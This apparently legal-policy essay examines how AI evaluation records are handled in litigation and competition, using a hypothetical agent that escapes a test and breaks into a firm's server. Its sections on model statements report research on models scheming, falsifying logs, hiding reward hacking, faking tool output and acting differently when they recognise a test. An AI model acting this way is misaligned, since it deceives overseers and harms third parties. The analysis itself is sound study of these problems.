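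A researcher who tests a model without anticipating a lawsuit has no work-product protection. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* concludes from the recent cases that the result often depends on who wrote the prompts and how closely a lawyer directed the work.

### How much the public gets to see

The parties normally exchange sensitive records under a protective order, which may have more than one level of secrecy. In *Concord*, Anthropic had marked thousands of prompts and outputs for the opposing lawyers' eyes only. Van Keulen thought that label was too strict for them and approved the ordinary "confidential" label instead. She allowed the stricter label for detailed usage figures and for training datasets that Anthropic had never disclosed. In the server case, the transcript might get the ordinary label, while a description of the developer's safeguards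 could get the stricter one. The firm's own engineers could not then read that description.

A record that is confidential during discovery may become public when someone files it with the court. US courts presume that the public may read their files, so anyone who wants a document sealed must justify it. Under the standard van Keulen cited, they must show good cause or, in some situations, compelling reasons.

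OpenAI recently lost most of its argument for keeping a user's ChatGPT conversations sealed in a lawsuit. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account over violent content months before the killings but had not told the police, and the province, a school district and others sued. In asking the court to seal the conversations, OpenAI cited a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy considerations in British Columbia.

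On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let the parties hide only practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and one name. A court following that approach could make the server transcript public with the technical details of the break-in blacked out and the agent's damaging remark left in. The transcript might stay secret if the developer settled before anyone filed it.

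### What the records can prove

To succeed in a negligence claim, the firm must show that the developer owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the firm's loss. Evaluation records could help prove most of this. A report of an earlier escape would show that the danger was foreseeable and, if managers had read it, that the developer knew about the danger. An older configuration file with the connection switched off would show that a safer set-up existed and cost almost nothing.

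The same records can help the defence. If the developer checked the network before every run and the fault appeared during the test, its logs may be its best evidence of care. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, says that evaluation records can help people harmed by AI, who often struggle to prove that a system caused the harm. It adds that companies also benefit from knowing which processes they can defend in court. A developer that stops testing to avoid creating damaging evidence would lose this defence, and could still be liable for a danger it should have discovered.

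Before a jury sees the transcript, someone must show that it is genuine, such as an engineer who can explain how the software recorded it. The developer's own reports are generally admissible as evidence against the developer. An outside evaluator's report may need a witness from the evaluator. The agent's written remark raises separate questions of hearsay and reliability.

Some gaps in the firm's case are legal rather than evidentiary. Many states don't let a business recover purely financial losses from a stranger in negligence, so the firm would want to show damage to its servers or data. Product liability fits even worse, because it generally covers products a company has sold or otherwise supplied, and this agent was still in testing.

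Product liability is more promising for people harmed by a released chatbot. In many states, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and an internal test comparing two sets of safeguards could be very useful evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists twelve such cases against OpenAI that a California court is coordinating. Several concern suicides, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which could put it outside product liability law. In a case against Character.AI, however, a court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features.

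One of the twelve cases is over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide prevention off its list of disallowed content and told the model only to "take care in risky situations", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen suicide victim's memorial* (2025). If OpenAI's files confirm this, the family could cite the earlier rule as a safer design the company already had. No ruling in these cases on access to OpenAI's internal safety tests has been publicly reported yet.

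### Meta's chatbot tests in New Mexico

A claimant has already used a company's internal tests of AI chatbots in court. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks, and in autumn 2025 the state also asked for Meta's chatbot records. Meta objected that chatbots were irrelevant and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for discovery. The state won at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

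NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, served as an expert witness and cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. These were apparently the same tests covered in Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If so, a company can't assume that keeping a product unreleased will keep its bad test results out of court.

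On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. Meta said it would appeal, according to News From The States.

It isn't clear how much the chatbot tests contributed, because the case was mainly about Instagram and Meta's other networks. After a second stage of the trial, the judge cited other internal research in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). In June 2019, Meta found in tests that Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors. An internal document from that month reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a short finding about chatbots, the judge cited another expert's testimony on how adults and adolescents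 could misuse them.

The jury had to decide whether Meta's public statements and omissions had misled people about risks on its platforms. Internal tests are useful evidence for this kind of claim because they can show both that a statement was wrong and that the company had reason to know it.

Meta has also tried to limit this type of evidence in a federal case brought by California and other states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied all five of its motions in July 2026. She objected that one of them would in effect eliminate "all of Meta's internal decision-making process and working knowledge", according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026).

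### When a safety report contradicts a public claim

The new state AI laws will produce more records that can be compared with companies' public statements. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that a developer may describe the same system differently to regulators, customers and investors, and that claimants will look for the differences.

The main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. Investors sued. In March 2025 a federal court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found that they differed enough for the investors to plead both that the statements were false and that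 the company had the state of mind needed for fraud. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the investors had not yet proved either point.

The court was also stricter about technical terms than about loose ones. It let investors sue over the claim that Cruise's cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term defined by an industry standard, but not over the claim that they were "fully driverless". Investors would have understood that phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car.

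In the server case, the developer might tell California in a confidential risk summary that its agents sometimes get out of test environments. If its chief executive told investors in the same month that all its tests were fully isolated, an investor who later lost money could use the summary to argue that the company knew the statement was false. The summary is exempt from public-records requests, but that alone wouldn't prevent the investor from obtaining it through discovery. Anthropic is likely to face more scrutiny of this kind if it completes the stock-market listing it filed for in October.

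Pao and his co-authors advise companies to check the factual basis of each claim before making it, and to watch for words such as "all" and "fully". They also recommend plain, non-technical language, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That is sensible legal advice, but readers might learn less from safety statements written this way.

### Does fixing the problem count against the developer?

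After the intrusion, the developer might add a check that stops a hacking test whenever it detects an internet connection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the firm could not use the new check to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A judge may still admit evidence of the check for another purpose, such as proving that it was feasible if the developer denies this.

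The rule covers measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely. A test doesn't do that by itself, even if it leads to a fix. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court refused to extend the rule to a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash. Other federal courts have generally treated such tests and reports the same way. If the developer reran the exercise after the intrusion and the agent escaped in 40 of 100 runs, the jury could probably hear about those runs but not about the new check.

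The rule does not protect fixes made before the harm. If an agent had escaped in the spring and the developer had repaired one test environment but not the one in the server case, the firm could use both the earlier escape and the incomplete repair as evidence. The rule limits only what the firm may use at trial, so the firm could still demand records of later fixes in discovery.

State rules against using later safety measures as evidence can be narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's rule does not apply to strict product liability, under which a claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. This could matter in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, which are in a California state court. By October 2025, OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations to a safer model and introducing parental controls. The families might be able to use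 those changes as evidence that the earlier design was defective, but not that OpenAI was negligent.

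## What does a model's own statement prove?

The agent in the hypothetical server case wrote that it knew the intrusion was against the rules. A lawyer who quotes this remark is claiming both that the agent produced the words and that they are true. A reliable log can settle the first claim. The second depends on whether the agent can accurately report its own knowledge and reasons, and experiments on this from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results.

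Some uses of the remark don't require it to be true. If an engineer had read a similar remark in the spring and done nothing, the injured firm could use that earlier remark to show that the developer had a warning. But the firm needs more than the remark to prove that the agent deliberately broke a rule.

### What the US evidence rules require

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement someone made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude it, with many exceptions, mainly because the other side can't question whoever made it. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, only a person can make such a statement.

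A federal appeals court applied the hearsay rule to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Prosecutors had to prove that border agents had arrested a man on the US side of the Mexican border. They used a Google Earth image showing a marker and its GPS coordinates. The court held that a marker the program had placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had asserted anything.

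The agent's remark is probably not hearsay for the same reason. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, takes this view of AI output in general in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This helps the firm get the remark into evidence but doesn't make the remark more reliable. People's statements quoted in the transcript can still be hearsay. If the agent had copied an engineer's email saying that the network was isolated, the email would need its own exception to the hearsay rule.

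The firm must also authenticate the transcript, which means showing that it is what the firm claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the transcript is genuine. For example, the firm can describe the system that recorded the run and show that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying.

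Judges and lawyers sometimes confuse authenticity with reliability, perhaps partly because of how the rules are worded. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the committee that criticised the provision on accurate results for mixing the two. An engineer's certification that the software saved every word correctly doesn't show that any of the words are true. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked the output of their tools, so an accurate log of what they wrote would contain false entries.

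Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even an authentic transcript if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The developer could argue that jurors would treat the remark like a guilty person's confession.

### Is the model its developer's agent?

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. If one of the developer's employees had written the remark about their own work, Rule 801(d)(2)(D) would let the firm use it against the developer as an agent's statement. If the model's remark isn't hearsay in the first place, the firm doesn't need that rule.

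Someone suing the developer might want a court to call the model an agent, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its agents know about their work. The court could then attribute the model's knowledge to the developer, even if no employee knew what was happening.

The usual legal view is that software can't be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Its comments describe computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The opposing argument is that a developer sets the model's task, controls its tools and benefits from its work, so the developer should be at least as responsible for a model as for an employee.

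A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote, without having to decide that the chatbot was an agent. The server case also differs because Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers, while the developer in the server case gave its model a hacking exercise and never asked it to speak for the company.

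The firm's task would be much easier if the developer endorsed the remark. For example, if the developer wrote in its incident report that the agent recognised it was breaking the rules, the firm could quote that as the developer's own statement.

### Roth's theory and proposed Rule 707

Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) is the standard academic work on this problem. Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that courts treat machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence, or as a method behind a human expert's opinion, although these categories were made for other things. She would ask whether a party is relying on the machine as a source of information. If so, the jury needs a way to judge the machine's credibility, as it would with a witness.

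A machine can mislead because of its design, a faulty input, an error in its analysis or an ambiguous output. Cross-examination can't expose these faults, so Roth would give the opposing party other tools, such as access to the machine before trial and to its earlier outputs on the same subject. In the server case, that would mean access to the model and the records of its other runs. If the agent broke into the server in ten runs and wrote in nine of them that it had permission, the jury should know about those nine runs.

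Proposed Rule 707 would deal with part of the problem. An expert who relies on AI must show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable, but a party might avoid this requirement by offering the AI's output without an expert. The committee published a draft rule in August 2025 to prevent this. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth's recommendations appeared especially influential. She wanted the rule to cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of the broader "machine-generated evidence".

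The committee met in May 2026 and decided not to move the rule forward for now. It did revise the draft. As Furman sets it out, anyone offering AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to show that the output:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

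This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note also includes questions about what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access.

Experts who discussed the new draft in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

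Rule 707 might not cover the agent's remark, which is more like an ordinary witness's statement about their own state of mind than an expert opinion. A model's summary of 1,300 transcripts, like the ones METR used in August, is much closer to what the rule is for. The model statements that jurors are most likely to misunderstand might therefore fall under neither the hearsay rule nor the new reliability rule.

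### Does written reasoning show why a model acted?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they usually change something and see whether the reasoning and the answer change too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or paraphrased it. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and only slightly in others.

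In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In one version, the researchers used the prompt to tell the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

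Because these results concern omissions, they make it risky to conclude that an agent was unaware of a rule just because it never mentioned the rule. They are weaker grounds for doubting a remark the agent did make.

Models can also give reasons that can't be the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models asked whether X is bigger than Y, and separately whether Y is bigger than X, sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, probably because they were biased towards "yes" on that kind of question. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This fault may therefore be rarer in court cases about newer models, though such simple questions are very different from a hacking exercise.

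METR found that models wrote down their reasoning more reliably on harder tasks. When it gave them clues that took several steps to use, they nearly always wrote the steps down, probably because they couldn't do the work without writing.

Breaking into a server takes many steps, so the agent's plan is probably a fairly good record of what it was trying to do, especially if the tool logs match it. METR's inference about why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face has some support of this kind. A comment about permission deserves less trust than the plan because the agent could have broken in without writing it.

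Behaviour alone can mislead too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin, so anyone who watched it play the original levels would have misjudged its goal.

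### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can be present without any written sign. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The best probe scored above 0.7 for each of the six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore differed between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that the models used the difference when deciding what to do. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

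In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. When the researchers altered this reasoning to make o3 appear aware of the test, covert actions became rarer, and when they made it appear unaware, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests.

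The study's best-known figure, a rise from 2% to 20.6%, is easy to misquote. It is the share of runs on alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was in such a test. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya explain in a March 2026 post for OpenAI that the rise happened during part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. That training included no alignment tests. On capabilities tests, this kind of awareness stayed at zero throughout.

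The figure doesn't show how often o3 recognised a test without writing that it had, and it isn't a rate of bad behaviour. The researchers measured misaligned actions separately, and in many of the alignment tests the rate rose or stayed similarly high. The figure also doesn't describe the o3 that customers used, which had gone through further training. For these reasons, a lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that o3 knew it was being watched a fifth of the time.

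The post also describes a test called Log Falsification, in which the model has an incentive to alter records. Between the end of capabilities training and release, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write about oversight. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell which had happened.

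Even the words a model uses can be hard to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it, and researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. GPT-5 used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety. An investigator who took this literally might wrongly conclude that Redwood Research was involved.

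In the server case, the agent may have believed that the outside firm's server was part of the exercise. If so, "not allowed" could have meant cheating at a game rather than breaking into a real company. The developer has the same difficulty if it cites well-behaved runs in its defence, since the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised a test.

### Role-play, leading prompts and missing safeguards

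Many tests put the model in an invented situation. In Log Falsification, the instructions give the model a goal and strongly push it to pursue it. If the model then writes that it will hide the bad readings, that statement is evidence that it will deceive under pressure in that role, but poor evidence that it would deceive during ordinary office work.

A prompt can also give a model a reason to say something. In one version of another test, the researchers told o3 that scoring above a certain level would block its release. In a second version, they told it that scoring below that level would. Awareness of being evaluated increased during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately. Quoting the model's remarks without the instructions would leave out what prompted them.

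In one published transcript, the model writes "they can't check. So we can lie" about answers it must copy to a safety review board. Shortly afterwards, it considers whether a hidden evaluation might catch the change. The model is still weighing its options, though the first passage sounds like a decision when quoted alone. OpenAI also cautions that the model's reasoning in these tests doesn't directly show why it took misaligned actions.

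A dangerous answer that a model gives while its safeguards are off is weak evidence about the product customers use. This is a problem for the Kansas suit against OpenAI. The answer may be better evidence that the developer should have contained the test.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an experiment in training models to report their own misconduct. After a model answers a request, a system message prompts it for a confession covering the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

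OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, rather than deception.

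In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Apparently the easiest way to score well on a confession was to tell the truth. The work was small-scale, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

In earlier research without this separation, published in March 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Together, the two experiments suggest that how developers use a model's statements in training affects how candid its later statements are. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because one dealt with reports made after a task and the other with reasoning during it.

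OpenAI's confession method resembles use immunity because a model's admissions don't lower the reward for its answer, but the two differ in important ways. A human witness hears a promise and decides whether to trust it, while repeated rewards change a model's behavior. Immunity only removes a penalty, whereas OpenAI's method rewards the admission. And if a court used the server transcript, the penalty would fall on the developer and leave the model unchanged.

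Legal use of models' statements could still make models less candid by changing how developers train them. A company that lost a lawsuit over an agent's remark would have a reason to train its next model not to make such remarks. Its transcripts would then look better even if its agents behaved no differently, and safety researchers would lose a useful warning. OpenAI's results suggest that this is possible but don't show how likely it is.

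### Chatbot answers as grounds for an investigation

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how six chatbots had responded when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey called the answers deeply misleading, suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer-protection law, and demanded internal records about how they shape their chatbots' responses.

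Critics objected that a ranking from best to worst is an opinion, so it can't be false the way a wrong date is. They also saw the letters as an attempt to punish companies for unflattering speech about a politician. Press reports pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot seemed to be the one that had refused to give a ranking.

The letters also make poor use of model statements as evidence. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and a single answer can't show that a company deliberately built in a bias. Bailey's demand would have had a stronger basis if someone had asked the question many times, varied the wording, and swapped in other presidents and subjects.

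### What a transcript needs before anyone relies on it

Anyone who wants to use a model statement fairly, in court or outside it, needs at least the following:

- **The full context.** This includes every instruction to the model, the tool results, and what it wrote before and after the quoted passage. The reader should also know whether the reasoning is raw or a summary, and whether anyone edited the log.
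- **The set-up.** The same model can behave differently with other tools, a different randomness setting or its safeguards turned off, so the record should identify the exact version and all of these settings.
- **The number of runs.** If the agent breaks in and makes its remark in 3 of 200 runs, the observed rate is 1.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. Failed and interrupted runs belong in the count, or the record should explain why someone left them out.
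- **The method of selection.** If an agent makes such a remark once in every 1,000 runs, a person who searches 5,000 transcripts has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The search terms matter, and so does the definition of a match. The scoring instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for instance, treat comments about being in a "sandbox" as signs of evaluation awareness, although an agent might use that word simply to describe where it is running.

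An evaluator who still has the model can repeat the server exercise, this time telling the agent that it may enter the outside server. If the agent still writes that it knows this is forbidden, the original remark is weak evidence of what it understood. If the remark disappears and the agent enters the server more often, the evaluator has good evidence that the rule affected what the agent did. Nobody can run this check on the research model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face breach unless the company restores it.

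## May competitors use what an evaluation reveals?

A competitor may generally use whatever a published evaluation reveals about another company's model. It can plan its products around the results, quote them to customers and copy the tests. Developers' contracts mainly forbid using a model's outputs to build a competing model. Trade-secret law protects what a company has kept private, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do with the information they share.

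Unlike a court, a competitor also doesn't need proof that a transcript is genuine or that the agent meant what it wrote. The transcript only has to help the competitor build or sell something.

### What a rival could learn

In the hypothetical server case, a rival with the full transcript would learn that an unreleased agent can break into a real company's server. This might lead the rival to move up its next release. The tool calls would show how the agent broke in. The rival could also use the instructions and scoring to work out how the evaluator tests models, and then train its own model to pass the same test without making it safer.

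Evaluators with deeper access see more valuable secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even a hint about a design can therefore be worth a lot of money. Developers may be reluctant to reveal the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), because others could infer parts of the design from them. Evaluators want these probabilities because they can then measure performance with fewer repeated runs.

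A developer that tests a rival's model also takes a risk, because its questions pass through the rival's servers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and held back the fully private ones.

The rival might also use the server case in its advertising. If it claimed, based on one misconfigured test, that the developer's agents routinely break into businesses, the developer could sue under the Lanham Act, which lets US businesses challenge competitors' false or misleading advertising. An accurate account that mentioned the misconfiguration would be much harder to challenge.

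### Training a model on another model's transcripts

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. A rival with only transcripts has to use the text instead. It shows the student each prompt and adjusts the student to make the teacher's reply more likely, which means reducing

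L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the next word or piece of a word in the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student gives it. The student can pick up the teacher's way of solving a problem this way, without the cost of discovering it.

Companies that seriously try to train a model on a competitor's output seem to want far more text than an evaluation produces. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But a small, well-chosen set can be enough for a narrow skill. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. With a technique that made it reason for longer, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition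 mathematics. The open model was already capable, so the examples probably drew out existing ability more than they added knowledge.

Unlike ordinary chat logs, evaluation transcripts usually come with scores, so a rival could keep only the runs in which an agent succeeded and train on those. A few thousand successful hacking runs might be more useful to it than a much larger number of conversations. Transcripts with the model's raw reasoning would be the most useful. In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users. The roughly 1,300 transcripts it showed METR after the Hugging Face breach contained such reasoning.

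### What the developers' terms allow

Customers own the outputs they get from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but both companies restrict how customers may use them. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Competing models | Customers may not access the service to build a competing product, including by training a competing model | Customers may not use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products |
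| Exceptions | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | Classifiers and similar models that the customer doesn't distribute or sell; models customised through OpenAI's own services |
| Getting around safeguards | Needs authorisation under a separate usage policy | Forbidden |
| Publishing test results | No specific restriction in the main terms | No specific restriction, but a broad clause on publicity |
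| The customer's prompts and outputs | Confidential; Anthropic may not train on them | Confidential; OpenAI may not use them to improve its services unless the customer agrees |

OpenAI has since replaced this version. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists OpenAI business terms dated 1 January 2026. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid using outputs to develop competing models, and they forbid extracting outputs automatically.

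Neither business contract makes an exception for evaluators. Most evaluators don't need one for the ban on competing models, because they aren't building any. They are more likely to break the ban on getting around safeguards, since many safety tests try to do that. An evaluator therefore needs the developer's permission, usually in a separate agreement. That permission may not cover rivals. For example, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, excludes work on competing products from the protection it offers AI researchers.

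Anthropic gives more detail on its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Customers may use Claude's outputs to train tools for tasks such as summarising text or detecting anomalies, so an evaluator could probably train a tool that flags suspicious transcripts. They may not train general-purpose chatbots or reverse-engineer Anthropic's training methods. The ban on reverse-engineering could cause trouble for an evaluator who wants to find out why a model misbehaves. Anthropic says the restrictions are partly for safety, because a distilled model would lack Claude's safeguards and Anthropic couldn't monitor how people used it. It also doesn't want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors.

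These contracts probably don't stop a rival from training on transcripts that an evaluator has published. OpenAI defines "output" as what its services produce from the customer's own inputs, so replies to somebody else's prompts seem to fall outside its ban. Anthropic bans accessing its service for a forbidden purpose, but a rival that downloads transcripts from an evaluator's website hasn't accessed the service. Anthropic also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competing model. An evaluator who handed a rival transcripts for training would break that rule, but ordinary publication probably wouldn't.

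A second gap may arise when a contract ends, because neither company names the ban on competing models among the clauses that continue afterwards. Anthropic adds that any clause continues if its essential purpose requires it, which could cover the ban, but OpenAI's list has no such addition. A rival that saved transcripts as a customer could argue that it may train on them after it leaves, although OpenAI would presumably reply that the ban applied to the outputs from the start.

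Some software companies forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an explicit DeWitt clause in its main terms, but OpenAI's publicity clause requires customers to get written permission before putting its name on their websites or in their marketing materials. Read literally, this would cover a table of test scores. OpenAI is unlikely to enforce the clause that way against researchers, because it has welcomed research about its models in a separate publication policy. A competitor that used the same scores in an advertisement would have less reason to expect OpenAI to allow it.

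### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic both published their results on 27 August.

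Both companies tested models that were already public, through the interfaces that paying customers use, though each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depended on it. OpenAI could see at least some of Claude's reasoning and published several passages. In one, Opus 4 recognises a trick to extract a password, decides not to reveal the password, and then repeats it in its reply.

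Anthropic used an automated agent to hold roughly 1,000 conversations in which the tested model replied 16 times, and another 250 in which it replied 40 times. If those counts are for each model, Anthropic collected about 26,000 replies from each OpenAI model it tested this way. It published only summaries and excerpts, and removed the dangerous details.

Neither company's description of how they set up the exercise mentions a limit on what the other may do with the transcripts. Unless they privately agreed otherwise, the standard terms applied, so Anthropic could keep its transcripts of o3 but not use them to build a competing model.

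Using an evaluation to improve safety is hard to separate from using it to compete. Anthropic found that o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's own best models, or better. If Anthropic's researchers had studied o3's replies to learn how to make Claude less sycophantic (less prone to flatter users or agree with them), they would arguably have been using a competitor's outputs to develop a competing model, but the result would also have been good for safety. Both companies wrote that they had learned from the exercise, and Anthropic added that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools.

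The companies disagreed over a similar question after the testing but before publishing the results. In late July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which cites WIRED.

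OpenAI replied that it is "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a comparison of how two models handle prompts about self-harm can be both a safety evaluation and product development. The prompts and replies would be the same either way, so Anthropic would have to know what OpenAI did with the results to tell which purpose they served.

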